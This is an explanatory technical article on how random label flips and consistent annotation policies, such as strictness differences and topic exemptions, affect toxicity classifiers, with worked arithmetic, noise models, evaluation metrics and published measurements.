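# Label Noise in Toxicity Classifiers: Random Label Flips and Systematic Annotation Policies

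## Toxicity classifiers, their labels and the kinds of label error

A toxicity classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a toxicity score or a decision, toxic or non-toxic. News sites and social platforms use these models to queue comments for human moderators, give commenters feedback, or let readers filter what they see. AI developers use them to clean training text and to grade the output of language models. Almost all toxicity classifiers are trained to reproduce the labels that people have given to example posts.

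Label noise is any difference between the labels a model trains on and the reference labels, which are the ones somebody has decided to treat as correct. Some noise is accidental, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Other noise comes from policy. An adult forum and a parenting forum may label the same joke differently, each quite consistently, because they follow different rules. These two kinds of noise probably harm a classifier to different degrees. In *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers for 30 servers of Pleroma, a social network of independently run servers, and found that performance fell more when they flipped labels at random than when they exempted one popular topic per server from the toxic label. How far that result generalizes depends first on where the labels come from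 and what counts as a wrong label.

### From posts to scores

The Perspective API was the standard toxicity classifier for most of a decade. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free service. Websites send it a comment and get back a score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and identifies 241 research papers that use or study it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Much of the API's design will remain in use. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, is trained on datasets that Jigsaw released. Newer models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take the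 definition of harmful content from a prompt, so whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as harmful.

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion. Between 3 and 10 crowdworkers then read each comment and label it as toxic or not.

Several tags have to become one label, and there are two common ways of doing this. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, compared three public datasets. Two of them, HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, use a majority vote, while Jigsaw's keeps the share of annotators who tagged the comment as toxic. If four annotators out of five call a comment offensive, the majority vote gives "offensive" and the share gives 0.8. The share preserves the fact that one person disagreed. It is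 shakier than it looks when few people voted, though. One vote out of three gives 0.33 and a hundred out of a thousand gives 0.10, and that gap may reflect nothing more than the luck of a three-person panel. (In the Jigsaw data the number of annotators per comment runs from 3 to 4,936.)

Small panels produce label noise even when no annotator makes a mistake. Suppose 40% of all potential annotators would call a post toxic. A vote of all of them would label it non-toxic, but a majority of three randomly chosen annotators would label it toxic about 35% of the time, and a majority of nine about 27% of the time.

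A yes-or-no label also requires a cut-off, either on the share of annotators who called a post toxic before training or on the model's score afterwards. Arhin and colleagues and Bin Zia and colleagues both cut at 0.5. Jigsaw's documentation, in a copy kept by ModsysML, recommends trying 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for researchers who filter training data. The choice of cut-off is part of the annotation policy, because a lower one brings in posts that fewer readers object to.

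Training then adjusts the model until its output for each comment is close to the label. Perspective's models belong to the BERT family (neural networks that learn general patterns of language before training on a particular task), and Jigsaw trained them on millions of comments from Wikipedia, The New York Times and other forums. The trained model scores new comments without human votes. Jigsaw intended the score to estimate the share of people who would call the text toxic, so 0.9 would mean nine readers in ten.

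It is safer not to take the intended meaning of Perspective scores literally. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial dataset, half toxic and half not, and that the scores do not track annotator agreement in any calibrated way. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, 49% fewer prompts came out toxic. Both problems affect any study that uses Perspective scores in place of human labels, as the Pleroma study did.

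### Three kinds of label noise

This example uses 10,000 posts, of which 1,760 (17.6%) are toxic and 8,240 are not. Bin Zia and colleagues measured that toxic share among the 1,394,512 posts that users of the 30 Pleroma servers wrote locally, counting a post as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5. The share was 12.15% when posts imported from other servers were included. Let $x$ be the text of a post, $y$ its reference label (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) and $\tilde y$ its label in the training set. The noise rate is the share of posts for which $\tilde y \neq y$.

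With random flips, every label has the same probability $\eta$ of coming out reversed, whatever the text says:

$$P(\tilde y \neq y \mid x, y) = \eta.$$

At $\eta = 0.1$, on average 176 toxic posts get the label "non-toxic" and 824 harmless posts get the label "toxic". Most of the wrong labels are on harmless posts because harmless posts outnumber toxic ones.

Class-dependent noise has one rate for toxic posts, $\eta_1$, and another for non-toxic posts, $\eta_0$:

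$$P(\tilde y \neq y \mid x, y) = \eta_y.$$

Annotators who label only clear cases as toxic might miss 20% of toxic posts and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. They would then mislabel 352 toxic posts and about 82 harmless ones, a noise rate of 4.3%.

In feature-dependent noise the probability varies with the content of the text:

$$P(\tilde y \neq y \mid x, y) = \eta(x, y).$$

Sarcasm or unfamiliar slang raises the probability that a post's label is flipped. A topic exemption, under which a community labels every post on some topic non-toxic, is an extreme case of flip probability depending on a post's content. Suppose 300 of the 1,760 toxic posts concern the exempt topic. The flip probability is 1 for those 300 and 0 for all other posts. The noise rate is only 3%, and anyone who knew the rule could predict every flip.

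Random flips are a special case of class-dependent noise in which the two rates are equal, and class-dependent noise is a special case of feature-dependent noise in which the rate depends only on the text's class. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds an intermediate model in which the rate depends on the class and on a group the example belongs to. If the groups are topics, this model can express a topic exemption. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls random flips "symmetric" noise, and a survey by Diochnos, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), calls them "random classification noise". Feature-dependent noise is mostly called "instance-dependent".

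Theorists usually limit the flip rates. For random flips, Diochnos requires $\eta < 1/2$, since at one half the label is completely random. For class-dependent noise the typical condition is $\eta_0 + \eta_1 < 1$, which means that a toxic post is more likely to get the toxic label than a harmless post is. The framework in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) imposes the same condition separately at every text $x$. A topic exemption violates that requirement, because on the exempt topic toxic posts flip with probability 1 and harmless posts with probability 0. The sum is exactly 1, and the label carries no information about whether a post is toxic. Guarantees that rest on this condition therefore do not cover topic exemptions, and they cannot explain why an exemption does a classifier little harm, if that turns out to be the case.

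### Mistakes and differences of policy

A noise model describes how wrong labels are distributed but not what causes them. A label is a mistake if the annotator would correct it on a second look, and it reflects a policy difference if they would stand by it.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research to pull the sources of variation apart. The label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

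$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ a stable tendency of the annotator and $\sigma_{ijt}$ a momentary slip, from fatigue for instance. This version assumes one truth for everybody. In a second version, the true label itself may differ from one annotator to the next, which seems the more natural reading for something like toxicity.

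Whether a labeling error is a mistake or a policy depends on whether the annotator would change the label on a second look, not on how consistent the error is. An annotator who has never come across a certain slur will miss it every time, but will probably change the label once somebody explains the word.

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators who sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That score could come from careless annotators who share a standard or from careful annotators who apply different ones, and telling which requires going back to the annotators. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their choices. In a second round, they judged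 all 1,933 pairs of label and explanation, including their own, without knowing who had written which. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it rejects it in the second round, and as legitimate variation if that annotator defends it, even if the others disagree.

Arhin and colleagues ran a simpler check on toxic text. Three of them labelled 100 posts twice, at least a week apart, under a rule that certain words make a whole text offensive. On average, they repeated 86% of their own labels. If each person slips on a given post with probability $e$, and slips are the only source of disagreement, two readings by one person differ with probability $2e(1-e)$ and three people fail to be unanimous with probability $3e(1-e)$. The 14% inconsistency within a person then implies 21% disagreement among three, so they should have been unanimous on about 79% of the posts, but they were unanimous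 on 64%. This calculation leaves out the few posts marked "undecided", and the sample is small. Still, it suggests that a fair part of the disagreement came from something other than carelessness, even though the three were colleagues working from the same guidelines.

A mistake is wrong by the annotator's own standard, while a policy difference is wrong only by someone else's. Arhin and colleagues contrast toxicity with an image dataset in which a kayak was labeled "dolphin". A kayak is a kayak in every context, but the same sentence can be offensive in one setting and normal in another. Calling one set of labels noisy because of a policy difference therefore assumes that the other set is the reference. In the example of the 300 toxic posts on the exempt topic, the community's labels contain 300 errors if Perspective's labels are the reference. If the community's labels are the reference,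 Perspective's contain those 300 errors, plus any harmless-looking posts that the community would object to and Perspective would not label toxic.

Perspective has a policy difference of this kind between its public definition of toxicity and its annotation scheme. The public definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation scheme let annotators tag a comment if either part applied. An annotator who tagged a rude comment that would drive nobody away therefore followed the instructions correctly, even though the comment is non-toxic under the public definition.

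### Scoring a classifier

Every measure of a classifier's performance compares its decisions with reference labels. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of posts the classifier gets right, but it is a poor guide for toxicity. A classifier that calls all 10,000 posts non-toxic is right 8,240 times, so its accuracy is 82.4% even though it detects no toxic posts. Its accuracy rises as toxic posts become rarer. It would reach 93% on Jigsaw's data, where only 7% of comments are toxic, and 99.7% on one Pleroma server where 0.3% of posts are toxic.

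Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are toxic. Recall is the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays low unless both are reasonably high. One can compute it for the non-toxic class as well, treating "non-toxic" as the thing to detect, and the average of the two F1 scores is the macro-F1. Each class counts equally in it, however small. Three made-up classifiers on the 10,000 posts show how the measures come apart:

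| Classifier | Posts flagged | Of these, toxic | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1, toxic | F1, non-toxic | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 82.4% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Cautious | 880 | 880 | 91.2% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Broader | 1,600 | 1,232 | 91.0% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The cautious classifier has slightly higher accuracy, although it misses half of the toxic posts. The broader one has higher macro-F1. A classifier that flags nothing still gets a macro-F1 of 0.45 (with the toxic F1 set to zero by convention), so a score of 0.84 is closer to the baseline than it may seem.

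These figures all depend on the cut-off, but the AUC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so a value of 0.5 means the ordering is no better than chance. For example, suppose two toxic posts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-toxic posts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The toxic post has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a toxic and a non-toxic post (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five scores would not change their order or the AUC, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier would no longer flag any of the posts.

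## What random label flips do to a classifier

Random flips pull a classifier's learned scores towards 50%. The order of the scores stays the same, and each score stays on its own side of 50%. A classifier with unlimited data and a flexible enough model would therefore make the same decisions as it would without the flips. Real classifiers have neither, and most lose some performance.

### How flips shrink the signal

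Let $p(x)$ be the probability that post $x$ carries the toxic label before anyone flips anything. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, since annotators disagree. After random flips at rate $\eta$, the post can carry the toxic label in two ways. Either the label was toxic and survived, with probability $(1-\eta)p(x)$, or it was non-toxic and flipped, with probability $\eta(1-p(x))$. The noisy probability is the sum:

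$$\tilde p(x) = (1-\eta)\,p(x) + \eta\,(1-p(x)) = (1-2\eta)\,p(x) + \eta.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$\tilde p(x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)\left(p(x) - \tfrac12\right),$$

so every post's distance from 50% shrinks by the same factor, $1-2\eta$. At 25% flips the factor is one half. A post at 0.9 moves to 0.7, a post at 0.1 moves to 0.3, and a post at 0.5 stays where it is.

Random label flips shift every probability cut-off except 50%. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that a cut-off of $t$ on the clean probability corresponds to $t + \eta(1-2t)$ on the noisy one, where $\eta$ is the flip rate. At 25% flips, Jigsaw's 0.9 cut-off for filtering training data would become 0.7. Somebody who kept the 0.9 would flag nothing, because no noisy probability can exceed 0.75. Menon and colleagues add that the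 classifier with the best F-score on noisy labels is in general not the best on clean ones. Flips also distort the average score. If 17.6% of a server's posts are toxic, the average noisy probability at 25% flips is 33.8%, so using it to estimate the share of toxic posts would give almost double the true figure.

The 10,000 posts from before, of which 1,760 are toxic, show what happens to the labels themselves:

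| Flip rate | Toxic posts that lose the label | Harmless posts that gain it | Posts labelled toxic | Share of these that are toxic | Data needed, against clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 412 | 2,084 | 80% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 176 | 824 | 2,408 | 66% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 440 | 2,060 | 3,380 | 39% | 4 times |
| 40% | 704 | 3,296 | 4,352 | 24% | 25 times |
| 50% | 880 | 4,120 | 5,000 | 18% | no amount is enough |

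When 25% of labels are flipped at random, 440 toxic posts are labeled "non-toxic" and 2,060 harmless posts are labeled "toxic", so only 39% of the posts labeled toxic are actually toxic. The non-toxic labels remain 93% correct. Random flips affect any rare class this way. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses a set of bird photographs in which, after 30% of the labels were flipped, about 60% of the photographs labeled "waterbird" showed land birds.

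A classifier can still learn from randomly flipped labels because its predictions depend on how often each kind of post is labeled toxic. Suppose 200 posts contain a certain slur and are all toxic, while 2,000 harmless posts are about gardening. If 25% of the labels are flipped, about 150 of the slur posts and 500 of the gardening posts will be labeled toxic. More of the toxic labels are on gardening posts, but the rate is 75% for slur posts and 25% for gardening posts, so a 50% cut-off separates them correctly.

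### What the flips cost in data

Similar arithmetic applies to whole classifiers. Suppose a classifier errs on a share $R$ of posts, judged by the reference labels. It disagrees with a noisy label if it errs and the label is intact, or if it is right and the label has flipped. Its expected disagreement with the noisy labels is therefore

$$\tilde R = (1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R.$$

Since $\tilde R$ rises with $R$, the classifier with the fewest errors on clean labels also has the fewest expected disagreements with noisy ones. Diochnos credits this result to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who proposed the random-flip model in 1988. The three made-up classifiers in the table of performance measures had error rates of 17.6% (the one that flags nothing), 8.80% (the cautious one) and 8.96% (the broader one). If 25% of the labels were flipped, their expected disagreement rates would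 be 33.8%, 29.40% and 29.48%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the cautious and the broader classifier halves, from 0.16 percentage points to 0.08.

The result holds only if the flips are purely random, they occur at a rate below one half, and performance is measured by the plain error rate. It does not extend to macro-F1. It does not require any of the candidate classifiers to be perfect. The result also holds only on average, so a worse classifier can come out ahead by luck on a particular training set.

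Luck is where the cost in data comes from. To pick the better of two classifiers, the gap between them has to stand out from chance variation, which shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If flips halve the gap, chance variation has to halve as well, and that takes four times as many labels. In general the requirement grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which gives the last column of the table. Diochnos states a bound of this form. To choose among $|\mathcal H|$ candidates, one of which matches the reference labels exactly, and end up with an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

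$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

independently flipped labels. With 1,000 candidates, an error target of 5% and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 8,500 labels when flips are negligible, 10,500 at a 5% flip rate and 34,000 at 25%. These totals are pessimistic, since sharper bounds exist that need far fewer labels for small $\varepsilon$. Models with continuous weights have infinitely many candidates, so a measure of the model's flexibility takes the place of $|\mathcal H|$, but the noise factor stays.

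The factor matters much more to someone with thousands of labels than to someone with millions. The 30 Pleroma servers averaged about 46,000 local posts each. At 25% flips, 46,000 labels are roughly as useful as 11,500 clean ones.

At 50% flips, the noisy probability is one half for every post and the expected disagreement is one half for every classifier, so the labels contain nothing to learn from. Beyond 50%, a classifier learns to predict the opposite of the correct labels. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call the point where accuracy collapses the tipping point. For $c$ classes with uniform flips, they place it at a noise rate of $(c-1)/c$, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with 100 training examples per class, and its accuracy on clean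 test labels held up until about the predicted point, then fell steeply.

The amount of random label noise a classifier can tolerate depends on the number of classes. With ten classes and 60% uniform flips, the correct label still appears 40% of the time and each wrong one less than 7% of the time. With only two classes, the same flip rate makes the wrong label more common than the correct one. Much of the evidence that neural networks tolerate very noisy labels comes from image datasets with ten or more classes, so we can learn little from it about a toxic/non-toxic classifier.

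### When one class has more flips than the other

Annotators seldom miss toxic posts and flag harmless ones at the same rate. If toxic posts flip at rate $\eta_1$ and non-toxic posts at rate $\eta_0$, the two routes to a toxic label have different probabilities, and the noisy probability becomes

$$\tilde p(x) = (1-\eta_1)\,p(x) + \eta_0\,(1-p(x)) = (1-\eta_1-\eta_0)\,p(x) + \eta_0.$$

If annotators miss 35% of toxic posts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, then $\tilde p = 0.6p + 0.05$, and $\tilde p$ exceeds 0.5 only if $p$ exceeds 0.75. A post that 70% of annotators would call toxic on a clean reading has a noisy probability of 0.47 and goes unflagged. Of the 10,000 posts, 616 toxic ones are labeled harmless and 412 harmless ones are labeled toxic, a noise rate of 10.3%. This is less than half the rate in the 25% example, but unlike in that example, some default decisions change even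 with unlimited data.

The ranking of posts stays the same, since $\tilde p$ still rises with $p$ as long as the two flip rates add up to less than 1. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) notes that training on such labels gives the same ROC curve as training on clean ones. The ROC curve plots the share of toxic posts caught against the share of harmless posts flagged at every cut-off, and the AUC is the area under it. According to *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on telling gamma rays from other cosmic particles, the only difficulty is finding the cut-off. In the example, moving it from 0.5 to 0.35 gives exactly the decisions that clean labels would have produced.

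Finding the 0.35 cut-off requires the two flip rates or a small set of trusted labels. Neither is needed to minimise the balanced error, which is the average of the share of toxic posts missed and the share of harmless posts flagged. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) points out that this error can be optimised directly on the noisy labels. The best cut-off for balanced error is the share of toxic posts in the data, which is 17.6% in the clean labels and 15.6% in the noisy ones. Since $0.6 \times 0.176 + 0.05 = 0.156$, both cut-offs select the same posts. However, because so few posts are toxic, the balanced error counts one missed toxic post as heavily as 4.7 false alarms, and not every moderator would agree with that weighting.

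### Why trained models lose performance

All of this assumes the classifier has learned the noisy probabilities exactly. An actual classifier estimates them from a limited number of posts, and it has the least data for rare words. Suppose a slur occurs in only three training posts, all toxic. With 25% flips, the probability that at least two of them are labeled non-toxic is 16%. If the slur occurs in 21 toxic posts, the probability that most of them are labeled non-toxic is 0.6%. An overall noise rate hides this difference because it is the same for common and rare words.

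A single wrong label can determine a classifier's output when a text contains a rare word. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) reversed 1,000 of the 9,632 training labels in a hate-speech dataset, then looked for the labels that caused particular errors. Their linear model classified "The people who can stop it are the ones who pay their wages" as hate. Correcting the label on one training post, whose only word was "Worker." and which was labeled "hate", reversed the decision.

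Pretraining teaches language models rare words, which should help, but they still need a minimum number of labelled examples. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to recognise names in newspaper text and removed most examples of one type of name. BERT needed about 25 correctly labelled examples to begin predicting that type and about 100 to predict it well. If a rare kind of abuse has barely enough examples, label flips could push it below such a threshold.

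Flips also make training more erratic. A logistic regression model adjusts its weights after each post in proportion to the difference between its predicted probability and the label. With clean labels, clear-cut posts barely change the weights of a model that is already right about them. The formula in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) can be used to calculate how flips change this. For a post with a 98% probability of being toxic, the average squared difference is about 0.02 with clean labels and 0.25 with 25% flips. At that flip rate it is 0.25 for every post, so clear-cut posts change the weights as much as doubtful ones.

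A model that is too simple has a further problem, which more data will not fix. Training minimises a smooth penalty because the number of errors is usually too hard to minimise directly. In logistic regression and most boosting methods (which add up many weak classifiers), this penalty keeps growing the further a post lies on the wrong side of the boundary. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains the consequence. If a straight boundary separates the posts perfectly and some labels are then flipped at random, that boundary still makes close to the fewest possible errors, but it probably no longer has the smallest penalty. A blatant insult with a flipped label may lie 6 units on the wrong side, where the logistic penalty is about 6.0. A borderline post half a unit on the wrong side has a penalty of about 1. The flipped insult therefore adds as much penalty as about six borderline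 posts, and the boundary may shift to reduce it. With the exponential penalty used by AdaBoost, an older boosting method, the ratio is about 245 to 1.

Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2008 that there are datasets that a straight boundary separates perfectly, but on which a linear model with any such convex penalty does no better than guessing after random flips at any rate above zero. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects later papers' statements of the theorem, several of which are broad enough to suggest that all these methods fail on noisy data in general. The theorem proves only that such datasets exist, not that toxicity data are among them, and the measurements below suggest that linear models usually lose a few points. In principle, a richer model avoids the problem because it can fit the noisy probabilities. So does a symmetric penalty, one whose values for the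 two possible labels always add up to the same number. According to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026), with such a penalty and infinite data, the best classifier on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones. The penalties in common use are not symmetric.

Flexible models, by contrast, can memorise wrong labels one by one. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) changed 40% of the labels in affected classes of two image datasets to a similar class, then trained a vision transformer for 40 passes through the data. By the end, the model reproduced at least 99.3% of the wrong labels it had trained on. Those flips followed a class pattern, but a network can also memorise flips that have no pattern.

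Classifiers tend to learn the correct pattern before they memorise wrong labels. Tänzer and colleagues trained BERT on name-recognition data with up to 50% of the labels scrambled. At first, performance rose quickly on both the training data and fresh data. It then levelled off for several passes through the data, during which BERT predicted the correct labels even for mislabelled examples. Finally, BERT began to fit the wrong labels, and performance on fresh data fell. When training stopped in the middle phase, 30% noise lowered performance by only 0.9%, though the loss was probably smaller than it would be with two classes, because the task has more. A network of the same design without pretraining had no such plateau. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that even simple linear models with many features learn the correct pattern first and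 memorise wrong labels later.

This makes early stopping an obvious precaution, and it doesn't require clean labels. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) stopped training when accuracy peaked on a held-out set with noisy labels, and the resulting models did well on clean test data. The ordering result explains why this should work for random flips. Each pass through the data produces a slightly different classifier, and the one that makes the fewest errors on clean labels is also expected to disagree least with the held-out noisy labels. The held-out set has to be larger than usual because label noise multiplies the differences in error rate between passes by $1-2\eta$, which makes them harder to detect.

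### Measured losses

How much performance all this costs depends heavily on the model. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared two linear models, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), with a random forest of 100 decision trees. They trained each on 8,000 small images, either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothes (Fashion-MNIST), after replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with a random wrong one. The 2,000 test images kept their correct labels. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage and the loss in percentage points:

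| Data | Model | Macro-F1, clean labels | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 89.9 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Digits | Linear SVM | 83.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Clothes | Logistic regression | 82.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Clothes | Linear SVM | 76.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Clothes | Random forest | 84.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

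The linear models lost between 2 and 7 points, while the forest never lost as much as one. The forest's losses are too small to distinguish from chance with 2,000 test images and one random seed, and its loss on the clothing images was smaller at 20% than at 5%. The forest is probably stable because it averages its trees. Each tree is trained on a different resample of the data, so trees misled by a wrong label can be outvoted by the others. The linear models had up to 7,850 weights for 8,000 images, which gave them ample capacity to fit flipped labels.

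These figures probably understate what the same flip rates would do to a toxicity classifier, which has two classes instead of ten. By the formula of Oyen and colleagues, flipping 20% of labels leaves 78% of the signal with ten classes and 60% with two. In this respect, flipping 20% of the digit labels is about as severe as flipping 11% of the labels on toxic and non-toxic posts.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped 20%, 30% and 40% of the training labels on Yelp reviews, which are either positive or negative, and then trained three older language models. GPT-2 went from 91.3% accuracy with clean labels to 90.7%, 88.8% and 75.5%. Qwen2 (half a billion parameters) went from 94.4% to 90.7%, 81.6% and 57.7%, the last not far above guessing. Llama-2 (seven billion) went from 94.1% to 91.6%, 95.1% and 85.1%. Flipping 30% of the labels is very unlikely to have improved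 Llama-2, so individual figures are uncertain by at least a few points. The overall pattern matches the theory well, with a modest loss at 20% flips, where training needs 2.8 times as much data as with clean labels, and a steep loss at 40%, where it needs 25 times as much. By contrast, putting typing errors into 40% of the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point.

How much random label flips hurt a toxicity classifier depends on the training method. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tested BERT on CivilComments, a dataset of news-site comments with 269,038 in its training set. It reports worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of 16 groups of comments. Each group consists of the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. With 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of labels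 flipped, worst-group accuracy was 69.0%, 57.6%, 57.2% and 50.1% for a training method called Group DRO, and 66.2%, 64.6%, 65.4% and 63.3% for another called AFR.

Group DRO and AFR are both meant to help neglected groups. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group has the largest training loss, but wrong labels also produce large losses, so this tends to magnify their effect. AFR can also give difficult comments more weight, but with noisy labels, tuning produced nearly equal weights, so training was close to ordinary training with the two classes balanced. AFR lost only 2.9 points when 30% of labels were flipped. The sweep did not include plain, unbalanced training, so it does not show how much a standard toxicity classifier would have lost.

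The small loss is more impressive given how few of the comments are toxic. The training set has 1,003 toxic and 5,541 non-toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam. After flipping 30% of the labels at random, only about 30% of the toxic labels in that group would be correct.

Yang and colleagues also varied the flip rate on their hate-speech data, using logistic regression, and saw no noticeable fall in accuracy up to 30%. Accuracy can hide errors on a rare class, so this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. They also counted how many training labels would have to change to reverse the decision on a given test post. For many posts, including some on which the model was very confident, changing under 2% of the training labels was enough even without added noise. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 30%, that number fell clearly while accuracy stayed level.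 A moderation team watching only accuracy would have missed that decisions on individual posts had come to depend on fewer labels.

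## What a consistent annotation policy does to a classifier

When labels differ because of an annotation policy, a classifier can learn the policy. Its predictions then match the labels of the annotators it learned from, and consistently differ on the same posts from the labels of anyone who follows another policy. More data won't remove this disagreement. Its size, and whether it can be corrected, depend on how the two policies differ.

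Chew and colleagues have a notation that helps here. For subjective tasks, they write the label that annotator $i$ considers right for post $j$ as

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the interpretation that the population shares and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's own stable departure from it. Think of both as positions on a toxicity scale. If two annotators differ only in strictness, $\delta$ is the same for every post. If an annotator exempts a topic, dialect or group of people, $\delta$ is large there and zero everywhere else. If an annotator has a different concept of toxicity, $\delta$ varies from post to post throughout the data. (This division is a simplification. Chew and colleagues also have a separate term for annotators who are permissive across the board.)

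### Strictness

Two annotators can agree on which of any two posts is worse and still disagree on where toxicity begins. Rasch models, which come from psychometrics, describe this situation. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) uses one to combine ten ratings of each comment into a single hate speech score. For one yes-or-no question, the model reduces to

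$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - \alpha,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the annotator says yes, $\theta$ is the comment's score and $\alpha$ is the annotator's "severity". The name is confusing, because a higher $\alpha$ lowers the odds of a yes. As *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains, raters with higher severity are less likely to find hate speech in a comment.

Suppose a lenient annotator's $\alpha$ is one unit above a strict annotator's. If the strict annotator has a 90% chance of calling a post toxic, the lenient one has a 77% chance. A 50% chance becomes 27%, and a 30% chance becomes 14%. The order of the posts stays the same because the model subtracts the same number from every score. With enough data, a classifier trained on the lenient labels therefore ranks posts just as one trained on the strict labels would, and has the same AUC. Moving its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.27 reproduces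 the strict annotator's decisions.

Leaving the cut-off unchanged can lower macro-F1 substantially. Suppose the strict annotator labels 1,760 of the 10,000 example posts toxic, and the lenient one labels only the worst 1,000 of those toxic. They disagree on 760 posts, or 7.6%. A classifier that reproduces the lenient labels exactly has a macro-F1 of only 0.84 against the strict ones.

A new cut-off can fix this only if the classifier still scores those 760 posts above the harmless ones, and too much consistency can prevent this. If the lenient annotator drew the line in exactly the same place every time, a post just below the line and a post about gardening would both always be labelled "non-toxic". With unlimited data, a flexible classifier would learn to score both at zero, and no cut-off could separate them. When annotators waver near the line, or panels split, their labels show that some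 non-toxic posts are closer to it than others. The Rasch model assumes this wavering. In practice, classifiers also give middling scores to posts that resemble both classes, so some of the ranking would probably survive even with a perfectly consistent annotator.

A difference in strictness produces label errors in one direction only, and the direction of the errors affects a classifier's accuracy as well as their number. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) trained logistic regression on 500 simulated examples and got 96.6% accuracy with clean labels. Flipping 30% of the labels in one class reduced accuracy to 80.4%. Also flipping 10% of the labels in the other class raised it to 84.2%, even though more labels were wrong, probably because the opposing errors pushed the decision boundary part of the way back. The gain did not appear in a simulation with 100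 training examples and a penalty on large weights, where accuracy was 75.9% without the extra flips and 75.0% with them. The flips were random within each class, so they only roughly approximate a difference in strictness, which changes the labels of borderline posts first.

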